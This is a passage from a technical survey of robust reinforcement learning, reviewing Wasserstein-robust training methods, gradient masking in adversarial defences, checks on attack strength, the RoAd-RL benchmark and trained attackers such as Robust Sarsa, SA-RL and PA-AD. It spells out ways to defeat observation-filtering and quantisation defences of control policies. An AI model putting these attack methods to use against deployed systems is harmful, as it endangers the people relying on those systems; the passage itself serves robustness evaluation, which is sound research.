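Abdullah and colleagues train a policy against an adversary that adjusts the simulator's parameters φ, such as masses and friction, around reference values φ₀. Their algorithm, WR²L, does not use the critic's gradient. They first used neural networks to model the adversary's dynamics, but these produced physically impossible transitions, such as a pendulum whose angle changed while its angular velocity stayed the same. Adjusting the parameters of a physics simulator instead rules out such transitions.

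The limit on the average squared order-2 distance is expensive to evaluate for every candidate φ. They therefore replace it with a second-order Taylor approximation around φ₀. The distance is zero at φ₀ and can't be negative, so the constant and linear terms vanish and leave

½(φ − φ₀)ᵀH(φ − φ₀) ≤ ε,

where the matrix H holds the second derivatives of the average squared distance. This is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that strongly affect the next state. If raising a parameter by 1 shifts next states by a root-mean-square distance of 0.01, for example, an ε of 0.01 allows that parameter to change by 10.

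The algorithm estimates H once before training and then alternates between two phases. To update the dynamics, it:

1. Draws random changes ξ to the parameters from a Gaussian with variance σ² and runs the current policy in each altered simulator.
2. Estimates the gradient g of the return with respect to φ as the average of ξ times the return, divided by σ².
3. Computes the point of the ellipsoid that would minimise the return if the return were linear: φ₀ − √(2ε/(gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g.
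4. Moves part of the way towards that point, and repeats.

It then holds these dynamics fixed and improves the policy with PPO, using 5,000 to 10,000 transitions per update.

The linear step is another gradient-norm approximation, with a predicted loss of √(2ε · gᵀH⁻¹g). But g is estimated from whole episodes in altered simulators, so it can reflect some sudden drops in return. Suppose the return is 100 until a parameter rises by more than 1, and 0 after that. The true slope at the reference is zero, but with σ = 0.5 the estimate is about −10.8, because some samples raise the parameter by more than 1. If the return also fell to 0 when the parameter dropped by more than 1, the estimate would be zero.

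In WR²L, the adversary sets the parameters for whole episodes, so it can't make a single next state jump with probability 0.01. Training therefore doesn't prepare the agent for the rare jumps that distinguish a Wasserstein ball from a norm ball, although Abdullah and colleagues cite rare large errors as a reason to use a Wasserstein ball.

They compared WR²L with PPO, TRPO and two robust methods, RARL and PR-MDP. In PR-MDP, an adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action. Each test result was an average over 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps:

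- On an inverted pendulum, they varied the pole length from 0.3 to 3.
- On Hopper and Walker2d, they varied the density of the torso around a reference of 1,750. The range on Walker2d was 500 to 3,000.
- On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they varied torso density and floor friction together.
- On Hopper and HalfCheetah, they also tested 1,000 simulators with random changes to all 11 and 21 parameters, respectively.

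They report that WR²L did best in all of these tests. In the last one, returns on Hopper clustered around 1,000 for PPO and 3,000 for WR²L. On HalfCheetah, PPO's returns were spread almost evenly, while WR²L's clustered around 4,500. This held even when the training adversary could change only density and friction, so some of the robustness carried over to parameters that had stayed fixed during training. Raising ε widened the range of simulators in which the policy did well. On HalfCheetah they compared ε values of 0.005 and 0.03, which correspond to radii of 0.07 and 0.17 because ε limits the squared distance. On Hopper and Walker2d, WR²L's wider range came with some loss of return near the reference.

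The evidence that WR²L outperforms other robust methods is weaker than these results suggest. RARL and PR-MDP appear only in the tests that vary one parameter, and the later plots compare WR²L only with PPO. Abdullah and colleagues argue that random sampling of simulators becomes impractical when many parameters vary, but they didn't test this. They couldn't find code for EPOpt, which trains on the worst of a random sample of simulators, and they report no other policy trained on randomised parameters. They also stopped training when the policy's randomness fell below a threshold that differed between tasks, so the methods may have had different amounts of simulation.

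### A dual formula inside an actor-critic

Hou and colleagues use the dual formula directly in WRAAC, an extension of advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy alongside a critic for V. For each sampled transition, the adversary moves the next state to lower the value the critic predicts, subject to a penalty for the move. The algorithm adjusts λ according to how much of the budget the move used, and both the critic and the policy then learn from the value at the shifted state. WRAAC doesn't need access to the simulator's parameters.

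Two of the formulas published by Hou and colleagues have signs that conflict with their own derivation, so a tester should check the signs before using them. Hou and colleagues work with costs, so a harmful shift should increase the critic's output, but their closed-form shift decreases it. Their update for λ increases λ when the adversary has unused budget, although it should decrease it. The algorithm also allows a gradient step for the shift, which has the correct sign.

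They usually sample one next state per action, so the adversary can't transfer budget from one possible next state to another, even when the dynamics are random.

The only test task was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The experiments used a Wasserstein distance of order 2 and a budget δ of 3. Because the cost is half the squared distance, this budget corresponds to a radius of √6, or about 2.45. That exceeds both limits that end an episode, which are a pole lean of about 0.21 radians and a cart position 2.4 units from the centre. An adversary with that radius could end any episode in one step, so no policy could be robust to it. The budget can therefore only be a way to tune training, not a claim about how large a perturbation the trained policy can withstand.

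Hou and colleagues compared WRAAC with ordinary A2C, running each policy 100 times under altered dynamics. With small changes to the force of each push, the two policies did equally well. When they raised the force from its default of 10 to about 100, WRAAC kept the pole up for longer. When they varied the pole's mass from its default of 0.1, both policies failed abruptly above 1.25. They conclude that pole mass is probably a poor parameter for testing robustness. But dropping a parameter because the new method shows no advantage on it overstates the method's benefit, so the results amount to one improvement and one tie on a very easy task.

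### State-Conservative Policy Optimization

Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, replace the Wasserstein ball with a norm ball around each next state. Their worst-case critic satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[min over y ∈ B(s′) of E[Q(y, a′)]],

where a′ is the policy's action at y. Here y is the agent's true next state, not a false observation. Like the ordinary Bellman equation, it has a unique solution for a fixed policy, and repeated updates converge to it.

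They apply the dual formula for the Wasserstein ball to one sampled next state, then assume that the value function is convex, which turns the ball into a norm ball. They acknowledge that the value function may not be convex, and offer the new objective as a practical alternative. Their version of the dual formula has ε where ε^p belongs. With p = 2, an ε of 0.005 would then give a radius of 0.07, but their algorithm doesn't use that term.

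The paper also says that the two objectives agree when transitions are deterministic, but this holds only if the adversary's transitions must be deterministic too. In the cliff example, the reference is deterministic, yet the order-2 worst case is 99 and the norm-ball worst case is 100. The paper's appendix mentions such rare jumps.

To avoid a search at every training step, they use the gradient-norm approximation. If U(s) is the critic's average value over the policy's actions in s, then

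min over y ∈ B(s) of U(y) ≈ U(s) − ε · (sum of the absolute partial derivatives of U at s).

SC-SAC modifies SAC by subtracting this penalty when training both the critic and the policy. Removing it from either one made the policy less robust. The penalty increased training time by about 32 per cent.

To check the approximation, they plotted a SAC critic around a randomly chosen state and found it nearly linear over short distances. That supports using the formula inside a small ball, even though their critics contain ReLU units and have no finite L. The critic could still drop steeply outside the ball.

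They rescaled each observation coordinate to have a standard deviation of 1 and set ε to 0.005, so the adversary could move each coordinate by half a per cent of its standard deviation. They chose this value by grid search on Hopper and reused it on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and a double inverted pendulum. Results were similar for values between 0.001 and 0.005, but values of 0.01 or more could hurt performance even in the original simulator. For a new task, they suggest starting the search at an ε that makes the penalty about 0.5 per cent of the objective.

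They trained with five random seeds and tested each policy in simulators with a different mass or friction. Every test point averages 160 episodes. The comparison policies were:

- **Ordinary SAC**, with the same settings apart from the penalty. SC-SAC was more robust to both kinds of change and had almost the same nominal return.
- **PR-SAC**, which trains SAC against an adversary that takes over the action with probability 0.1. SC-SAC had a higher return in most tasks, partly because PR-SAC had lost nominal return in several of them.
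- **SAC with domain randomisation**, trained on random values of either mass or friction. These policies coped well with changes to the parameter they had trained on but poorly with changes to the other, whereas SC-SAC coped with both.

The comparison with domain randomisation shows that SC-SAC can help against a change that nobody anticipated. It doesn't show that SC-SAC is better than randomisation in general, because it doesn't include a policy trained on random values of both parameters.

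Kuang and colleagues also drew the mass and friction from Gaussians cut off at three standard deviations, and measured 100,000 returns per task. On Hopper, the mass could differ from its reference value by up to 60 per cent. SC-SAC's returns were more concentrated at high values than SAC's on every task except the double pendulum, where the two were similar.

These tests, like those of WRAAC, measure how well a policy performs in a few altered simulators. They don't measure its worst-case return within the ball used in training, because no adversary searches that ball after the policy is trained. The two-parameter tests of WR²L come closest, because they show the return alongside the distance from the reference dynamics. A reader can look for the lowest return within a given distance, but only among simulators that differ in density and friction.

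SC-SAC would be easy to attack with its own perturbation set. At each step, the tester would compute the gradient of a critic trained for the frozen policy, shift the simulator's state by −ε times the gradient's sign, and let the episode continue. The resulting return would be an upper bound on the worst-case return in the norm ball, provided that the simulator accepts the shifted states.

### A policy gradient for the worst case

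The methods above approximate the adversary's problem and then update the policy as if the adversary's choice were fixed. But changing the policy also changes the worst dynamics, so this may not give the right gradient. Hafsi and colleagues determine when it does, for episodes of fixed length and a Wasserstein ball of the same radius around the next-state distribution of every state-action pair.

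For example, suppose the policy has one parameter θ and the adversary has two possible dynamics, under which the agent earns θ and 2 − θ. The worst-case return is the smaller of the two. It rises with slope 1 below θ = 1 and falls with slope −1 above it. At θ = 1 both dynamics are worst cases, and the worst-case return has a slope in each direction but no gradient.

Hafsi and colleagues prove a general version of this for one step of the Bellman recursion. When the policy parameters move in some direction, the worst-case value changes at the lowest rate among the worst-case distributions. The slope on the other side of the current parameters is the highest of these rates. If the worst-case distribution is unique at every step, the two slopes agree, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the dynamics held fixed at the worst case. Alternating methods such as WR²L therefore follow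 the correct gradient only if they find the true worst case and it is unique.

The result assumes that states and actions lie in compact sets and that rewards and reference dynamics vary continuously. It also assumes that the policy's probabilities are differentiable in its parameters, with a limit on how fast their logarithms can change. A sudden loss of reward when a robot falls violates the continuity condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the cliff example as stated.

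A second version of the gradient formula, based on the dual problem, also requires a unique best multiplier and a unique best shift for each next state. The cliff example violates this condition too, because at λ = 100 staying and jumping are equally good for the adversary. Such ties are common when the worst case splits the probability of one next state between two destinations. The version based on the worst-case distributions can handle these ties.

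With finitely many states and actions, the slope results hold without the extra stability conditions needed in continuous spaces, and a linear program finds all the worst-case distributions. For this case, Hafsi and colleagues construct a training method in which the policy's worst-case return never falls from one update to the next. The method can still stop at a local optimum.

For larger problems, the method uses the dual formula to train neural networks. In tests on finite problems, it found policies close to those from exact dynamic programming. It was also tested on one continuous control problem, where a neural network has to approximate the value function.

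## When a gradient attack's result can be trusted

When an attack leaves the return high, either the policy is robust or the search was poor. A failed gradient attack is good evidence of robustness only if five conditions hold:

1. The attack searches the set that the claim is about, with the same norm, radius and units.
2. It differentiates through everything that turns the observation into an action, including any filter in front of the policy.
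3. The gradients are informative, so following them raises the surrogate loss.
4. The search has converged, so more iterations or new starting points would not raise the loss much further.
5. A higher surrogate loss goes with a lower return.

Image classification has a long record of defences that failed this standard. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to uninformative gradients. New attacks that kept to the limits stated in the original papers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen more defences. Each attack was based on the defence's paper and source code. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor,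 Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), the reported robustness of all thirteen was too high, even though guidelines for testing them already existed.

### Causes of gradient masking, and remedies

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to the attack, for instance by making it tiny, noisy or misdirected. The harmful perturbations still exist, and a different search may find them.

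One cause is saturation, where an output becomes so extreme that its gradient rounds to zero. Take the three-sensor policy used earlier to illustrate FGSM, which goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and multiply its weights by 100. At the true state, z is now 40, and the probability of right is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. A 32-bit number can't represent that difference, so the computer stores exactly 1. A program that computes the gradient of −log π(right) from this stored value gets zero, and FGSM returns the true state unchanged. But moving each reading by 0.2 can bring z down to −30, which makes the agent go left almost every time. The tester can fix the attack by changing its loss so that it lowers z directly. The gradient is then (200, −100, 50), and FGSM finds this perturbation. For a continuous policy that squashes its torques into a fixed range, the tester can likewise attack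 the values before they are squashed.

Quantisation, which rounds inputs to a limited set of values, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow's example places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, the staircase only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network is about as fragile as before, even though the gradient is now nearly always zero.

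Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real quantiser when it computes the output but replaces it with a differentiable stand-in when it computes the gradient. If quantising changes the input only slightly, the identity function can be the stand-in. Suppose a filter rounds the three sensor readings to the nearest 0.1. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA uses the policy's gradient at the rounded point, and FGSM again moves the readings to (0.1, 0.3, −0.4), which the filter does not change. The forward pass must still use the real quantiser. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

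Thermometer encoding, one of the defences tested with BPDA, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding's designers trained a network on their own attack and reported 80 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Images prepared against a different network lowered the accuracy to 67 per cent, which was a warning sign. BPDA lowered it to 30 per cent, well below the roughly 50 per cent that an adversarially trained network achieved without the encoding. BPDA with the identity function also defeated bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels.

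A defence may also add randomness, by perturbing the input or switching off parts of the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. Against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a numerical instability, which reduced the accuracy from its claimed robust level to zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to such tests, recommends first fixing the random draw and checking that the attack then succeeds, because if it still fails, randomness isn't the reason.

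Filters with memory cause another problem in control tasks. Suppose a filter replaces each sensor reading with the median of the last five. If the reading is rising steadily, the newest value is the largest of the five, so a small change to it leaves the median unchanged. An attack that considers only the current action therefore gets a gradient of zero. But two steps later that reading is the median, and the perturbation reaches the policy in full. The tester can replace the median with a moving average when computing gradients, and choose the perturbations for several steps together.

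Testers often remove an awkward component and attack what is left. This is a transfer attack, because the perturbation is computed on one system and used on another. Pintor and colleagues describe an evaluation that dropped an image-compression step before computing the attack. They detect this problem by checking whether the perturbation fools the simplified system but not the real one.

Training alone can also cause masking, even when no component of the network looks suspicious. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained an image classifier on FGSM perturbations of size 16/255. Its accuracy was 71 per cent on clean images, 88.5 per cent under FGSM at that size, and zero under PGD. Training had made the first gradient step misleading. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found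 masking in networks trained with a method meant to protect private data, not to resist attacks. For some settings, the success rate of PGD levelled off below 100 per cent after about ten iterations, a pattern others had taken as a sign of robustness.

Restarts help when a search gets stuck, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that at least ten random starting points have worked well. A random start is essential for losses such as MAD's, whose gradient is zero at the true state. The attack should also return the best point it has visited. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had succeeded.

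In a critic-based attack, the critic can mask gradients even if the policy doesn't. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned Q-function may drop sharply after a tiny change in the action when the true value hardly changes. Following its gradient then leads to an action with a low estimated value that is hardly worse in reality. When they train the critic for Robust Sarsa, they therefore penalize the largest change in Q within a small ball around each action, for example of radius 0.05. This smooths the critic and gives the attack a more reliable direction.

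### Vector-quantised observations

*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses quantisation to defend control policies. During training, the method learns a codebook of K typical values for each sensor reading, and the policy receives the nearest of these instead of the actual reading. The paper uses K = 8 for Walker2d and K = 16 for Hopper and Ant. A smaller K makes the agent more robust but discards more information, so the nominal return eventually falls.

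The quantiser should give some real protection. Suppose a reading lies between −1 and 1, the eight codebook values are evenly spaced at −0.875, −0.625 and so on up to 0.875, and the perturbation budget is 0.05. The quantiser maps a true reading of 0.10 to 0.125, and no allowed perturbation changes that. But a perturbation can move a true reading of 0.03 to −0.02, which the quantiser maps to −0.125 instead of 0.125. This changes the policy's input by 0.25, five times the budget.

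If the readings are spread evenly, 35 per cent of them lie within 0.05 of a boundary. Walker2d has 17 readings, so the adversary could switch about six of them at a typical step. Quantisation therefore blocks most perturbations and magnifies the rest. Which effect matters more depends on the policy.

Luu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the loss of value. It is proportional to the largest difference, over all states, between the quantised true observation and a quantised false one. The bound doesn't show that quantisation helps, because the largest difference occurs at a boundary. In the example, quantisation raises that difference from 0.05 to 0.25 for each reading, which makes the bound worse. Their experiments are better evidence. Luu and colleagues trained SAC with and without the quantiser and attacked both agents with random noise, MAD's loss and a loss that lowers Q, using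 ten PGD steps for the last two. Each score below is the normalised return averaged over several budgets and five training seeds, and higher is better.

| Task | Agent | Random noise | MAD's loss | Lower Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | SAC | 84.4 | 42.1 | 40.4 |
| Walker2d | SAC with quantiser | 88.9 | 65.4 | 50.9 |
| Hopper | SAC | 65.2 | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| Hopper | SAC with quantiser | 72.5 | 50.2 | 45.5 |
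| Ant | SAC | 71.5 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Ant | SAC with quantiser | 78.5 | 41.9 | 39.3 |

The quantiser raised the score in every row and beat rounding to evenly spaced values in nearly all of them. On the Atari game Freeway, under ten-step PGD with a budget of 5/255, an ordinary DQN scored 0, a quantised DQN scored 28.1, and RADIAL scored 28.5.

Luu and colleagues report no adaptive attack. They say such transformations are hard for an adversary to circumvent because they are not differentiable. But BPDA was designed to attack non-differentiable defences, and it had already defeated bit-depth reduction in 2018. They also don't explain how the attack's gradients get through the quantiser. If the attack used the true gradient, which is zero, PGD could do little better than random noise. Since it did much more damage than noise, the attack probably treated the quantiser as the identity function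 when computing gradients, as their training code does. That would be a basic form of BPDA, so the scores would deserve more trust than the paper's description suggests.

Even so, an identity gradient contains no information about which readings are near a boundary, so ten small steps may make large changes to readings that can't switch to another codebook value. An attack designed for this defence would list the codebook values that each reading can reach. If six readings can each take two values and the rest can't switch, the policy has only 64 possible inputs, and the tester can compute the surrogate loss for all of them. Even if all 17 readings could switch between two values each, there would be 131,072 inputs. The quantiser therefore makes an exact search possible at each step in low-dimensional tasks such as Walker2d, without using gradients. Until someone runs this search, the scores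 show that the defence helps against standard attacks, but how much it would help against a better one is unknown.

### Which diagnostic checks carry over to control

Testers of image classifiers look for results that would be impossible if the attack worked properly. An attack with more iterations, a larger budget or access to gradients should do at least as well as one without these advantages. If it does worse, something is wrong with the search. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies these checks to Sabre, an image defence that had appeared more robust to 100 steps of PGD than to a single step of FGSM. Sabre's evaluation had not included adaptive attacks, gradient-free attacks or random noise. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

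In classification, the loss is closely tied to the attacker's goal, because a high enough loss on an image means the network mislabels it. In control, the return depends on hundreds of actions, and a perturbation also changes which states the agent visits next. Several of the checks can therefore fail even when the gradients are good.

| Check | Innocent reason for failing it in control | Better version |
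|---|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat single-step ones | A higher surrogate loss may go with a higher return | Compare surrogate losses on the same saved states |
| Gradients beat random noise | The surrogate may favour harmless actions | Try another loss before blaming the gradients |
| Gradients beat gradient-free search | A search over whole episodes optimises the return itself | Give both searches the same surrogate and state |
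| Larger budgets do more damage | The attack may overshoot or help the agent | Keep the lowest return found at any smaller budget |
| Very large budgets succeed | The policy may not need its observations | Compare with observations from unrelated episodes |

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 results include a failure of the random-noise check. On Hopper, one version of SA-PPO earned 3,665 under an attack guided by the critic from training and only 3,080 under random noise. That gap is more than five standard errors over 50 episodes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Robust Sarsa, which also uses gradients, reduced the same policy's return to 1,403, so the policy's gradients were informative. The fault lay with the loss that the weaker attack optimised, rather than with gradient masking, which such a failure would suggest in image classification.

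To separate these causes, a tester can save about 1,000 observations from ordinary episodes and run every search from each of them, which removes the effect of visiting different states. PGD should reach a surrogate loss at least as high as FGSM's on nearly every observation, and it can never do worse if it starts from FGSM's output and keeps the best point. If PGD falls short of this, the problem is in the search or the gradients. If PGD reaches a higher surrogate loss but leaves the agent with a higher return than FGSM does, the problem is probably the surrogate, provided the gap in return is larger than chance would explain.

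The same saved observations can show whether the search has converged. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of iterations. Pintor and colleagues suggest tracking the best loss so far, and treat an attack as unfinished if the last ten iterations account for 1 per cent or more of the total improvement. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the first check on their most robust Atari agents, and going from 10 to 50 PGD steps didn't lower the reward any further. This suggests that the search had converged, but not that it was optimising the right loss.

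Random noise is a much weaker control in reinforcement learning than in image classification. For images, testers try 10,000 or more random perturbations of each image and count the image as broken if any of them works. For control policies, they usually draw noise only once at each step, and the errors partly cancel over an episode. A closer equivalent would draw thousands of false observations at each step and show the policy the one with the highest surrogate loss. If that loss is linear and depends equally on every reading, the best of 10,000 draws achieves about 70 per cent of the largest possible effect with 8 readings, about half with 17, and about 11 per cent with Humanoid's 376. This random search is therefore a strong test when observations have few readings, but testers can conclude little from its failure when there are many. Single-draw noise is still worth running because it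 shows how much damage inaccurate observations do in general.

The large-budget check needs the most adjustment. An unlimited attacker can turn any image into a grey square, so a classifier's accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing. Policies have no equivalent universal level, but a tester can estimate one for a particular policy by showing it observations recorded in unrelated episodes and measuring the return. With a large enough budget, an attack on the true observations should reduce the return at least as much, since it could have replaced them with those same recordings. If the return barely changes with unrelated observations, the task or the policy makes little use of observations, and attacking them can't test much.

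Passing all the checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. In Gomes's experiments, a published defence called Feature Scatter behaved almost as it should. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 71.5 per cent under FGSM and 67.5 per cent under PGD. A gradient-free search did about as well as PGD, and PGD with an unlimited budget brought the accuracy to zero. Yet AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, reduced the defence's accuracy to 39 per cent at the original budget of 8/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient.

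### RoAd-RL

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a software library and a benchmark for testing reinforcement learning agents against attacks. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, where the agent observes 8 numbers and must land a spacecraft, and on Highway, where it observes 25 and must drive in traffic. They combined the six agents with four attack settings (none, FGSM, PGD and JSMA) and eight defence settings, which makes 192 configurations. For each configuration, they ran 40 episodes with each of three random seeds at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

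The defences are filters that change the observation before the policy receives it. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations, feature squeezing rounds each reading to 4 bits, outlier clipping limits unusual readings, and a detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it did not flag. The score is the area under the curve of return plotted against attack budget, divided by the same area with no attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no change. The table gives some of the results.

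| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | PGD with smoothing | PGD with outlier clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.871 | −0.467 |
| LunarLander PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 | 1.316 | −16.4 |
| LunarLander SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 | 0.752 | −0.846 |
| Highway DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| Highway PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 | 0.530 | 0.302 |

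Mohan and colleagues conclude that some defences do more harm than the attacks they are meant to stop. This conclusion is well supported and doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks. With the detector in place, the LunarLander DQN scored almost the same under all three attacks (−2.018, −2.019 and −2.027), so the damage almost certainly came from the detector. Feature squeezing also hurt this agent, cutting its score under FGSM from 0.793 to 0.547. That doesn't contradict the results of Luu and colleagues, who trained their agents with the quantiser from the start, whereas Mohan and colleagues applied the filter only during testing. The low score of the undefended LunarLander SAC under PGD is also sound evidence of fragility.

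On the LunarLander DQN, FGSM did more damage than PGD. A likely reason is that PGD took only ten steps of ε/10, so any change in a gradient's sign left it short of the full ε that FGSM always uses. If three of the ten steps go the other way, the reading ends up only 0.4ε from its true value. Gomes used 25 steps of ε/10, enough to reach the full ε even with several reversals. Mohan and colleagues suggest that FGSM did more damage because one gradient step is enough to push the observation across a sensitive decision boundary, but that doesn't explain why ten steps do less.

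Gradient masking or a poor surrogate could also explain the result, and so could chance, since the table has no error bars. The experiment can't show which of these is the cause, but in any case the PGD scores for DQN shouldn't count as the result of a strong iterative attack. PGD's large effect on the SAC agent in LunarLander shows that the code can work, so the problem may be specific to the discrete-action agents.

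The attacks also bounded perturbations differently for the two kinds of agent, using the largest-coordinate norm for agents with discrete actions and the Euclidean norm for those with continuous actions. With 25 readings, a Euclidean ball of radius ε lets the adversary change all of them by the same amount only up to ε/5. The scores of about 1 for Highway SAC therefore come from a much smaller perturbation set than the scores for Highway DQN, so readers can't compare the two agents' robustness directly.

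None of the results for defended agents meet the second condition, because the library computes the attack on the undefended policy and applies the defence afterwards. Smoothing improved the LunarLander SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but this shows only that smoothing disrupts perturbations computed for an agent without it. Averaging three observations reduces offsets of +ε, −ε and +ε to ε/3, but an adversary that knows about the smoothing can use +ε every time, which keeps the average at +ε. Even against these weak attacks, the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that temporal smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance", since it roughly halved the score of Highway SAC.

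For the LunarLander PPO agent, undefended scores exceeded 1 under all three attacks. Mohan and colleagues rightly warn against calling this robustness. The agent was already close to a random policy, and they suggest that small perturbations helped it as random noise might. They didn't run a random-noise attack, which would have tested this explanation directly and shown whether the small losses on Highway DQN came from the gradients or just from inaccurate observations.

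All 21 published scores for Highway PPO are 1.000, across three attacks and seven defence settings, including no defence. The same defence filters cut Highway SAC's score to as little as 0.153, so they would very likely affect a PPO agent that used its observations. The simplest explanation is that the PPO agent does the same thing whatever it sees, such as always slowing down. Another is a bug that prevents the altered observations from reaching the policy. A tester could check both in minutes by counting the actions the agent takes and then showing it random observations. If the agent ignores its observations, its scores can't be used to judge the attacks or the defences.

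Mohan and colleagues describe Highway as largely robust to attacks. None of their attacks lowered any undefended Highway agent's score below 0.969, so there is no evidence that the attacks work on this task. Testing larger budgets could provide that evidence. If the DQN or SAC agent still drove well after a large change to every reading, the attack would need fixing or the task would need replacing. If the agent crashed, the benchmark would have an attack that works, and the tester could then look for the smallest budget at which it succeeds.

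## Attackers trained against the policy

A gradient attack that passes every check can still miss the worst case, because it optimizes each perturbation for its effect on the current step. To find damage that builds up over an episode, testers train an attacker by reinforcement learning. This is possible because the victim's weights stay fixed during the test, which makes the victim part of the attacker's environment.

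### The attacker's decision problem

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker of a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP of its own. Each step goes as follows:

1. The attacker sees the true state s.
2. It picks a false observation ŝ from B(s). This is its action.
3. The victim draws an action from π(· | ŝ), so the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a).
4. The attacker receives −r when the victim earns r.

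An optimal policy for this MDP is a worst-case adversary for the victim. For example, the delivery robot earns 97 if the attacker makes it pause. On the cliff path it earns 99, or 10 if the attacker perturbs it a second time there. The attacker's return is therefore −97 for the pause and −10 for the cliff path with the second perturbation. An attacker that has tried the second perturbation a few times will learn to send the robot along the cliff, which a one-step attack never does.

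In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used this MDP to find the adversary that keeps sending the gridworld agent into a trap. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each visit, and they report its return as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted total. With their discount factor of 0.9, the return can't fall below −10.

If the victim has memory, its next action depends on more than ŝ, so the attacker's problem is no longer Markov in the true state alone. The tester can restore the Markov property by adding the victim's memory to what the attacker sees. This memory is the hidden state for an LSTM victim, or the readings still in the filter for a victim that uses the median of the last five readings.

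The theorem applies to an attacker that solves its MDP exactly. A neural network attacker trained for a few million steps may be far from an exact solution, so its result is still only an upper bound.

### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa learns only part of the attack. It trains a critic for the frozen victim and leaves the search for perturbations to gradient descent:

1. Run the victim and record each state, action and reward together with the next state and action. (The initials of these five items spell Sarsa.)
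2. Train a network Q on these records.
3. At each step of the test, use projected gradient descent to find the ŝ in B(s) that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)) the most, holding s fixed.

The critic minimises

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum makes the critic's estimates consistent from one step to the next, and the second is the smoothing penalty. If λ is too small, the critic may be jagged. If λ is too large, the critic becomes almost flat and its gradient contains little information about which actions do harm.

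The tester needs the victim's network to compute gradients, and enough episodes with rewards to train a critic. The attack doesn't need the critic from the victim's training.

Robust Sarsa is not guaranteed to be optimal, because even a perfect critic's estimates would not account for later attacks, as in the delivery example. The critic may also be wrong about actions the victim didn't take. A deterministic victim takes only one action in each state, so the records contain no returns for other actions there, and the network has to extrapolate from similar states. Adding another loss can strengthen the attack. On undefended PPO in Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 1,036 under Robust Sarsa and 884 when they combined it with MAD.

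### SA-RL

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the attacker's MDP directly. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. It works as follows:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ, with one number for each coordinate of the observation.
2. The attack projects s + Δ into B(s) and shows the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the attacker receives the negative of its reward.
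4. After each batch of episodes, an algorithm such as PPO updates the attacker's network.

SA-RL doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. It only needs to run the victim many times and record the true states and rewards. Gradient masking therefore doesn't weaken it, so it is a useful check on gradient-based attacks. If a defence resists PGD and Robust Sarsa but fails under SA-RL, uninformative gradients are a likely reason.

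*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* describes an attack as having an "optimal formulation" if every exact solution of its objective is a worst-case adversary. SA-RL meets this definition, while attacks that choose each step's perturbation separately don't. But the definition doesn't cover how well an attack searches for a solution. SA-RL has to learn a number for every coordinate of the observation: 11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant, and thousands for an Atari frame. Early in training, its perturbations are close to random noise, which hardly affects most victims, so the rewards give it little to learn from.

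### PA-AD

The PA-AD attack reduces this search by using the fact that the environment responds only to the victim's action. Two false observations that lead to the same action are equally good for the attacker. PA-AD therefore learns which action to cause and computes the observation afterwards. For a deterministic victim:

1. A network called the director reads the true state and names a target action.
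2. A search procedure called the actor uses the victim's gradients to find an observation in B(s) that brings the victim's action as close as possible to the target.
3. The victim acts on that observation, and the director receives the negative of its reward.
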